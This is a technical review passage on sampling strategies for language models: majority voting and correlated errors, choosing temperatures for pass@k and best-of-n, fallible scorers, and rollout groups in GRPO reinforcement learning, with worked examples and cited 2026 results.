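Voting often helps less than you would expect from the first column of the table. For any one question, chains with separate seeds are independent draws from the same distribution, so one chain's mistake doesn't make the next chain more likely to err. The common explanation that voting falls short because the model's errors are correlated is easy to misread on this point.

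The correlation appears when the questions are pooled. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a benchmark's questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A chain on a randomly chosen question is right 60% of the time. If the first chain is wrong, the question is probably from the harder half, so the chance that a second chain is right falls to about 38%, even though the first chain has no effect on the second.

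Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between one chain being right and another being right. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the average of these N votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

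The formula doesn't measure how accurate the vote is. In the example above, ρ is 0.375, so eight votes count as 2.2, which suggests a small improvement over one chain. But if every question has only two possible answers, a large vote gets all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong, and accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. If the errors on the hard questions are scattered over many answers, each rarer than the right one, a large vote gets everything right. ρ is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether each chain is right, not on which wrong answer it gives.

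Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, make the same point about stored test results. If a log marks each response only as right or wrong, researchers generally can't work out how accurate a vote would have been, because they don't know which responses agreed. Storing the final answers as well as the scores would let them study voting later.

### Reasoning makes errors agree more often

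Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason can't test this well, because the two also differ in training and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can each answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

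Althoubi measured agreement among errors with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if five chains are wrong, three with the answer 12 and two with 15, then four of the ten possible pairs match and the index is 0.4.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
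| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (easier contest mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. A reasoning model's remaining errors may come from harder problems, on which any model's errors might agree more, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. The mathematics comparisons now used only 12 to 28 problems each, and all of them come from two models in one family, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

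This suggests that voting should help less when reasoning is on, but it removed at least as large a share of the reasoning models' errors as of the others'. Across eight models on MATH-500, going from one chain to eight removed 25% of the errors in both groups. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models started at about 95% or 96% and had few errors left to fix. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

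Althoubi explains this by two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning makes wrong chains more likely to give the same answer, which hurts voting on problems where most chains are wrong. But it also makes those problems rarer. Fewer than half the chains were right on 13.6% of problems with reasoning on, compared with 36.9% with reasoning off. On the remaining problems, the vote is almost always right regardless of how the wrong answers are distributed.

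The direct test of the first effect was inconclusive. When only a minority of chains were right, voting still gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

Althoubi's figures also show that turning reasoning on can be a better use of tokens than voting without it. On MATH-500, one reasoning chain from Qwen3-8B was right 94.8% of the time and used about 5,300 tokens. Voting over eight answers without reasoning was right 89.4% of the time and used about 9,600 tokens.

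### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 chains at T = 0.7 for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The vote was less likely to be right than a single chain on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

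These results are compatible. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the correct answer is its most likely answer only on the third. Sampling one chain per question gives an average accuracy of 30%. A vote over many chains gets the first two wrong and the third right, for an average of 33%. Voting lowers accuracy on two of the three questions, but only by 20 percentage points each, and it raises accuracy on the third by 50 points.

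So Bahuguna's result isn't a reason to avoid voting if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible. But it shows that voting can be a poor use of money on hard questions, since Qwen needed 64 times as many chains to gain less than three points, and that a voted answer to a hard question can look far more reliable than it is. Neither model uses extended reasoning, and Llama's single-chain accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

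A system could in theory vote only where voting helps. Bahuguna sampled eight chains first, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. For Qwen, this used about 40 chains per question on average and scored 36.8%, almost the same as always using 64. The method saved computation but didn't identify the questions on which voting does harm.

Giving more weight to confident chains doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found similar results with PaLM, which scored 74.1% when votes were weighted by their chains' length-adjusted probabilities and 74.4% when all votes counted equally.

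Bahuguna's measurements suggest a reason. Even in chains that disagreed with the leading answer, the chain's own answer was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next option. The reasoning has almost entirely determined the answer by the time the model writes it. The useful variation between votes therefore probably arises earlier in the chain, where a score based on the final token can't detect it.

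### Giving the voters different prompts

If the chains tend towards the same wrong answer, giving them different instructions might stop this. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems and a limit of five hours on one graphics processor. The standard system ran gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem at T = 1.0 with the same prompt. It averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

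Nitarach then gave some voters other instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the constraints. Three mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight voters used the same alternative prompt, most scores were between 36 and 39. A prompt that told voters to write code first scored 41, but only 38 and 34 when repeated.

These results are no evidence that varied prompts help. They also don't support Nitarach's stronger conclusion that more prompt diversity steadily lowers the score, because each mixture was tested only once and the three scores differ by no more than ordinary run-to-run variation.

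Nitarach's explanation, that sampling at T = 1.0 already removes the correlation between errors, also rests on a flawed estimate. The estimated ρ was negative on all 19 problems where it could be computed, but the estimator takes the model's accuracy on a problem from the same votes whose correlation it measures. When N votes include both right and wrong answers, the estimate is always −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three votes and −0.14 for eight, regardless of how correlated the model's errors are.

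A simpler explanation is that separate seeds already make the votes on each problem independent, so new prompts can help only by changing which answer the model favours. A prompt that weakens the model's reasoning may lead it to favour a wrong one. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompts, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same eight votes.

### The best temperature for voting

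Voting over many chains can work best at a temperature slightly too high for a single chain. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on GSM8K and harder mathematics problems at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. As the temperature rose, single chains became less accurate, but votes with enough chains for the result to settle became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. With fewer chains per vote, the best temperature was lower.

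An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a low temperature a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 55% of the time. At a higher temperature, it gives the right answer 35% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, and the remaining 35% are other wrong answers that each appear only once.

| Votes | Accuracy at the low temperature | Accuracy at the high temperature |
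|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

With enough votes, the higher temperature is more accurate, but a lead of five points takes about 700 votes to show up reliably. With few votes, the lower temperature is more accurate, even though its most common answer is wrong. In other cases, raising the temperature can remove a lead that the right answer had.

In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) also found that the best temperature rises with the number of votes, but changes slowly beyond 32 votes. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task. The lower range conflicts with the peak near 1.0 that Li and colleagues report, so neither is a reliable rule. Both studies used mostly small models without extended reasoning.

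Du and colleagues also propose a way to choose the temperature without labelled answers. They measure the average entropy of the model's token probabilities as the temperature rises. The entropy grows slowly at first and then sharply, which they take as a sign that the text is becoming incoherent. Their method picks the temperature at which the curve of log-entropy starts to bend upwards, just before the sharp rise.

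In newer models, temperature seems to have little effect on voting within the usual range. In single runs of Nitarach's system, gpt-oss-120b scored 38 at T = 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2 with min-p truncation, compared with the average of 39.3 at 1.0. Nitarach calls 1.0 the best setting, but the differences are too small to rank the four. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similarly small changes for a model that refines a block of text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 improved voting results by 1.2 points on GSM8K but lowered them by 0.7 on harder mathematics and 0.4 on a test of truthfulness.

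The best temperature can vary between questions even when average accuracy stays flat across temperatures. Wu and colleagues, who found this pattern, propose dividing the votes among several temperatures and stopping early on easy questions. This avoids having to pick one temperature, but most of their evidence concerns whether any attempt succeeds (pass@k) rather than whether the correct answer wins the vote.

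### Choosing the temperature and the number of votes

The developer's recommended temperature is again a reasonable start, especially for a vote of three to ten chains. With 32 or more chains, 1.0 is also worth testing if the recommendation is lower. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains because most of the gain comes early, and later evidence doesn't contradict this.

A test of temperature and vote size needs a few hundred questions with known answers. Drawing 32 chains per question at each of two or three temperatures is enough, because results from subsets of those chains can be averaged to estimate the accuracy of every smaller vote. The best-scoring setting should then be retested on new questions, because the top score in a large comparison is partly due to luck. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, compared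 25 combinations of settings on GSM8K and chose the best one. The usual 95% upper limit on its error rate was too low in 22.5% of trials, instead of the expected 5%.

The test should also use the real time limit, because when the time per problem is fixed, more votes leave less time for each chain. In Nitarach's competition runs, gpt-oss-20b's correct answers fell from 31.0 with 8 votes to 26 with 32 votes.

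During use, the votes already cast can show whether more are needed. Li and colleagues consider the leading answer settled when its share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by 1.16/√N, or 0.18 when N, the number of votes, is 40. But their derivation treats the two shares as independent, although each vote for one answer is a vote the other doesn't get. A model split evenly between two answers would pass this test about one time in four. It is safer to require a lead of more than twice the square root of the number of votes cast for the top two answers. With 40 such votes, the split must be at least 27 to 13.

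### Detecting a shared mistake

A vote can settle on a wrong answer. Li and Long found that wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems for both gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that, without labels, agreement shows only that an answer is stable.

How well agreement among chains predicts a correct answer depends on the model and the task. Althoubi compared random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For the two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, the right answer had more agreement in 92% to 96% of pairs. On GPQA Diamond, the figure ranged from 61% to 80% across the eight models. Bahuguna found that when at least 75% of chains agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

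Before the system goes into use, it can be tested on labelled questions from the actual task. Grouping these by the leading answer's share of the votes shows how often that answer is right at 60%, 80% or 100% agreement. If accuracy is low even among near-unanimous votes, high agreement doesn't justify skipping a human check. The questions the vote got wrong are also worth examining, because more votes might fix an error if the right answer is close behind and the others are scattered, but won't if one wrong answer leads by a wide margin.

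Without labels, one way to check a vote is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the vote from 50% to 29%, so part of the original agreement depended on the position of the options. If reordering the options or rewording the question changes an answer, that answer deserves little trust, however many votes it had.

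A model may give the same answer each time a question is reworded and still be wrong. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and found that 60% of all errors stayed largely the same across reworded versions. The two models shared these persistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would by chance, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A stronger check is to test the answer itself, for example by substituting it into the original equation or running the code.

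## Drawing many attempts and keeping the best

When a computer can check answers, a system can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. One success among a thousand failures is then enough, whereas a vote among the attempts would discard it. A sampling setting that barely changes average accuracy can therefore determine whether the system solves a hard question. If the checker makes mistakes, though, each extra attempt is another chance for it to accept a wrong answer.

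Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, assumes a checker that never errs. Real systems can use best-of-n, which draws n attempts and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer is often a reward model, which is trained to rate outputs. Even when some attempts are correct, the selection method may not choose one of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct attempt on 98% of 128 mathematics problems when it had thousands of tries, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its attempts stayed near 43%.

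### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.1, the formula gives 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and over 99.9% for a hundred. It doesn't apply to attempts with linked random numbers.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw N attempts and count the c correct ones. Using c/N in place of p gives a result that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p grows. The standard estimator, which Wu and colleagues use, avoids this bias by counting the groups of k attempts that contain no correct one:

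pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

Suppose two of ten attempts are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, 56 include only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting 0.2 into the first formula gives 49%. The estimator needs at least k attempts per question.

The formula also has to be applied to each problem before averaging. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 27% of its attempts right, which would mean a pass@10 of 96% if every problem were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

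### Why small changes in accuracy can matter

Suppose a benchmark has one easy question and one hard question, and raising the temperature lowers the success rate on the easy one from 90% to 88% but raises it on the hard one from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| Attempts per question | Average pass@k, lower temperature | Average pass@k, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
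| 1,000 | 81.6% | 99.7% |

The higher temperature has slightly lower average accuracy but does far better with a thousand attempts. Wu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern despite the flat average accuracy. On the 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's pass@k curves for different temperatures moved apart as k grew.

For a single question, the temperature with the highest success rate on one attempt, p, is also the best for any number of attempts, k, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, always increases with p (Jeong, 2026, *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*). The common explanation that a large number of attempts rewards variety therefore isn't quite right for a single question. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because the best temperature differs between questions and a larger k gives more weight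 to the hard ones.

Jeong illustrates this with an invented benchmark in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. The success rate per attempt is 0.60 − 0.30T on easy questions and 0.25 + 0.15T on hard ones, for temperatures T between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three and 0.67 for ten. It approaches 0.78 as the number of attempts grows, but with that many attempts almost every question gets solved at any temperature in the range.

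The best temperature can also fall as k rises. In another of Jeong's examples, only a fifth of the questions are easy, and the hard ones benefit strongly from a higher temperature. The best temperature is 1 for a single attempt and 0.72 for three. Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall as k rises if raising the temperature helps low-success questions proportionally more (or hurts them less) and each pass@k curve has a single peak. Whether a real model meets those conditions has to be measured. A 2021 study of OpenAI's Codex found the usual rise, with the best temperature near 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

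### How single questions respond to temperature

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured these preferences directly. They tested two Qwen3 models (0.6B and 8B), Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B. The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500, and Hi-ToM, which asks what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and about 10,000 for harder programming questions.

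They define a question's temperature profile as the model's success rate on that question at each temperature. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy and always gives the same answer, so the profile starts at either 1 or 0. If that answer is correct, the success rate usually declines as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, the success rate usually climbs to a single peak and then declines. In many of these cases, the peak is at a temperature very close to zero.

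Part of this regularity comes from the method, because Orly and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each question's results and required it to have only one peak. They report that the measurements deviated from this pattern on few questions, and that most deviations were small enough to be noise.

To compare questions, they define hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success:

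H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the success rate at the question's best temperature. For small p, H is close to 1/p, so a question with a 1% success rate has a hardness of about 100. The 63% is 1 − 1/e, which keeps the formula simple.

Success rates on harder questions tended to peak at higher temperatures, but not always. On MATH-500, excluding questions that peak near zero, the average peak temperature rose with hardness from 0.74 to 0.90 for GPT-OSS 20B and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Mistral, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. The range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak success rate also narrowed as hardness rose, so a poorly chosen temperature was more harmful on harder questions. For each tenfold increase in hardness, the range narrowed by about 0.39 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but by only 0.05 for Mistral.

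For a given k, only some of these questions affect the choice of temperature, because very easy questions get solved anyway and very hard ones almost never get solved. An extra attempt helps most when a question's hardness equals k. By Orly and colleagues' formula, the gain from an extra attempt stays above about 37% of its maximum for single-attempt success rates of roughly 2% to 27% when k is 10, and 0.02% to 0.3% when k is 1,000.

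### One temperature or several

If different questions are answered best at different temperatures, dividing the attempts among several temperatures might help. Wu and colleagues found an average gain of 7.3 percentage points from this across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. But they compared 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6 with the combined attempts at all their temperatures, about twelve times as many.

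That difference alone could produce much of the gain. Suppose a model solves a question once in 2,000 attempts on average, at every temperature. It has a 40% chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts and a 99.8% chance within 12,288, so the question can easily seem to need a different temperature when it only needs more attempts. One of Wu and colleagues' examples has this problem. Qwen3-4B solved a question about counting the zeros of a function in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Even if the true success rates were equal, both successes would fall at the same temperature half the time.

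Wu and colleagues ran one control with a comparable number of attempts, in which Qwen3-4B made 13,312 attempts at T = 0.7 on each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. Attempts beyond the first 1,024 produced new correct answers, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind them invalid, so no new problems were counted as solved. Checking the reasoning matters because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Spreading the attempts over different temperatures solved two more problems than the control, a gain of 6.67 percentage points.

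So more attempts don't explain the whole gain in that test, but the test covers only one model and 30 problems. On the same benchmark, the gain over T = 0.6 was 13.3 points, or four problems. This suggests that changing the single temperature from 0.6 to 0.7 would have produced about half of that gain.

Orly and colleagues used the temperature profiles to calculate the best way to divide k attempts among temperatures, and compared this mixture with using a single temperature for all k. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, every fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the mixture at some value of k. Choosing the best single temperature for each k closed most of this gap. Across all four models on LiveCodeBench and every k up to 512, the mixture then led by at most half a percentage point on the questions used to choose the settings, and about one point on held-out questions.

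A two-question example shows why mixing temperatures gains so little. Suppose the questions have different best temperatures. Each question has a 1% success rate at its own best temperature, almost zero at the other question's, and 0.6% at a temperature in between. With 200 attempts per question, all at the middle temperature, each question has a 70% chance of being solved at least once. Splitting the attempts evenly between the two best temperatures gives each question only 100 useful attempts, and the chance drops to 63%. When successes are rare, splitting is better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than about twice the rate at the middle one. Questions of similar difficulty often share a temperature where each success rate is at least half its peak, so splitting doesn't help.

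Spreading attempts evenly across temperatures also did worse than using a tuned temperature in their tests. With 16 attempts, Mistral solved 41.9% of the programming questions using the even spread and 47.5% at the best single temperature. The comparison probably understates how well a better-chosen range would perform, because the spread ran up to T = 2.0, where Mistral almost never succeeds. Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2 and suggest leaving out 0.1 to 0.3 as well.

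Orly and colleagues also excluded questions that a model never solved or solved less than once in a thousand attempts at its best temperature. Some of these matter when k is around 1,000, because a question solved on average once in 2,000 attempts still has about a 40% chance of being solved in 1,000. Wu and colleagues' gains may come partly from such questions, so the case for a single temperature is strongest up to a few hundred attempts.

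The two results are broadly consistent. Both show that the best temperature differs between questions, which average accuracy doesn't reveal. With labelled questions to tune on, one temperature chosen for the intended k captures nearly all the measured benefit. Without them, spreading attempts evenly over a moderate range of temperatures, such as 0.4 to 1.2, is a reasonable hedge. Neither result shows that spreading attempts this way does much better than using a single tuned temperature for the same number of attempts.

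### When the scorer makes mistakes

All of this assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that a checker accepts a correct attempt with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns a random accepted attempt. Any one attempt is accepted with probability s = ap + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the system returns a correct attempt with this probability:

(ap / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

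The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as n grows, so more attempts bring the result closer to the first factor but never above it. The table uses a = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Attempts | Pass@n, p = 0.2 | Correct answer returned, p = 0.2 | Pass@n, p = 0.1 | Correct answer returned, p = 0.1 |
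|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 65% | 43% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 100% | 50% |

This also shows how a higher temperature can hurt. If it lowers the success rate on a question from 0.2 to 0.1, pass@100 hardly changes, but the system returns a correct answer 50% of the time instead of 69%. The example assumes that the checker is equally good at both temperatures. If the extra wrong answers are obviously wrong, f may fall, which would make the loss smaller. On a hard question where a higher temperature raises p, the ceiling rises too.

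Real checkers are often worse than the one in the table. In Iyengar's analysis of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of them. The original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o, because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. A checker therefore needs retesting when the model changes.

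#### When more attempts make the result worse

In the example above, extra attempts stop helping but do no harm. They can make the result worse when the highest-scoring attempt is returned, because this method favours outputs with the most extreme scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that more attempts can make a flawed reward model's errors easier to exploit.

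Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The highest of n scores from such a curve is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, correct answers usually win when n is small. As n grows, the best wrong score rises faster and eventually overtakes the best correct one, at around:

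n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, but about 3,000 when it is 1.25. Because a small error in measuring the spread can change the estimate so greatly, the formula is better for showing whether there is a risk than for choosing an exact n.

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n accuracy usually rose more slowly than pass@n, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. They also tried stopping early when the scores so far suggested that accuracy had started to fall. With the reward model most prone to this decline, stopping early improved accuracy and saved computation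 where a larger n lowered accuracy, but it didn't raise accuracy elsewhere.

These experiments varied n but not temperature. There is some evidence that best-of-n, like pass@k, benefits from a higher temperature as n grows. Jeong cites this result from Du and colleagues' study of voting. It suggests that the benefit of finding more correct answers can outweigh the extra risk, at least with a good enough scorer.

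#### How far selection can shift the output

Best-of-n does limit how far the returned outputs can drift from the model's ordinary ones. Rank every possible output by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Taking the best of n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1), which is never more than n. The average logarithm of this factor over the returned outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

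KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a shift of about 1.84 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. If several outputs can have the same score, it gives an upper limit on the shift. Because the shift grows slowly, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n as already effectively restrained unless n grows exponentially. It suggests that this is why one method with an added restraint improves little on the ordinary version.

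But a small average shift can still do harm. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs contain a flaw that always gives them the highest score. Best-of-16 then returns a flawed output 56% of the time. If a higher temperature makes the flaw appear in 10% of outputs, best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time. The formula doesn't cover the effect of raising the temperature, because it measures the shift from the distribution at whatever temperature is already in use.

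#### Whether more checking helps

Adding judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA's science questions, the vote improved the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

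Extra tests can fail for the same reason. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines programming problems with a false premise, where the system uses tests written by a model to choose among 64 programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed the rate of avoidable wrong choices on one benchmark and lowered it by at most about three points on another. The tests seem to contain the same false premise, which more tests of the same kind can't fix.

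Using a verifier can also lower the success rate when a model makes only one attempt. Iyengar found that a coding agent's success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a verifier filtered its only attempt, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

### Choosing a temperature for 1, 10 and 1,000 attempts

Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench is a useful worked example because its best temperature changes a lot. These are Orly and colleagues' results for the 359 questions that it solved often enough to include:

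| Temperature | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 12 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 32.5% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| 0.8 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 43.9% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 37.4% | 42.7% | 89.1% |
| 1.4 | 7.2% | 25.2% | 29.7% | 75.2% |

The best setting is 0.3 for one attempt, 0.8 for ten (it is best at both 8 and 12), and about 1.0 for a thousand (it is best at 1,024). At 512 attempts, 0.3 would score 23 points lower than the best setting. Using 0.8 for everything would score only about 2 points lower than the best setting at one attempt and 1 point lower at 512.

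The other models need less temperature adjustment on the same benchmark as the number of attempts changes. GPT-OSS 20B does best at 0.8 or 0.9 for any number of attempts, and Qwen3-0.6B at 0.7. Qwen3-8B does best at 0.1 for one attempt and between 1.1 and 1.3 for 16 or more, but using 1.1 for a single attempt lowers its score by only 1.3 points. For a newer model with no test results, the developer's recommended temperature is therefore a sensible default even for many attempts, and 0.8 to 1.0 is a good range to test if the recommendation is lower.

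Results on tasks with few possible answers are harder to interpret, because repeated guessing can succeed by chance. On Hi-ToM, Qwen3-8B's best temperature was 2.5 for one attempt and 3.0 for 16 or more. Orly and colleagues had kept only questions with a low success rate, and each question lists 15 options, so 16 blind guesses would include the right one 67% of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of extreme temperatures there probably comes from lucky guesses, which don't help a system that can't tell them from real solutions.

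To choose a temperature for ten attempts, it is enough to draw 50 to 100 attempts per question at three temperatures, such as 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and apply the pass@k estimator. A test for 1,000 attempts needs at least that many per question at each temperature. This larger test can save money by focusing on questions the model rarely solves, since the easy ones will pass at any reasonable setting. The test questions don't have to match the real workload closely. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures using heavily distorted mixes of easy and hard questions, most choices still scored within 10% of the best on the original mix, although the choice was less stable for Mistral at k = 4.

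If a fallible scorer makes the final choice, the test should measure the accuracy of the answers the scorer picks, not pass@k. As with votes, one set of 64 scored attempts per question is enough to simulate best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 at each temperature. If pass@k keeps rising with more attempts while the accuracy of the chosen answers levels off or falls, a better scorer will help more than further attempts. With a reliable pass-or-fail checker, the system can stop at the first accepted attempt, which saved 5% to 25% of the computation in Iyengar's simulations on programming problems.

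## Sampling during reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a checker to train a model, by making the kinds of attempts that pass more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, depends heavily on randomness, because a model that writes the same attempt every time learns nothing from having it checked. Training also tends to reduce the variety it depends on. But in some runs that seem to have lost variety, the actual problem is that the program that writes the attempts and the program that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities.

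### How a group of rollouts becomes an update

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of G rollouts, often eight, and a checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − group average) / s

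Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and s is 0.46, so the advantage is 1.62 for each correct rollout and −0.54 for each wrong one.

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Greedy decoding guarantees this outcome, and so does giving all eight rollouts the same seed.

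Rollouts that differ can still all get the same reward. If each one is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a group without signal is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Success rates of 0.98 and 0.9 give the same figures as 0.02 and 0.1, so very easy prompts waste as much work as very hard ones. The formula doesn't apply to rollouts with linked random numbers.

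In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 37,970 mathematics prompts eight times each before training. On 51.4% of them, its answers were all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and generates more until the batch is full. Koyluoglu instead sorted the prompts by difficulty and continually updated an estimate of which levels were producing mixed results. This removed 55% to 96% of the groups without signal and raised the best accuracy gain from training from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points. DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy, so choosing better prompts can provide signal with fewer rollouts than replacing discarded groups.

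A group can be useful for training even if it isn't evenly split between correct and incorrect answers. Koyluoglu proves that the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is proportional to the spread of its rewards. In a group of eight rollouts, the sum with one correct answer is about two-thirds of the sum with four.

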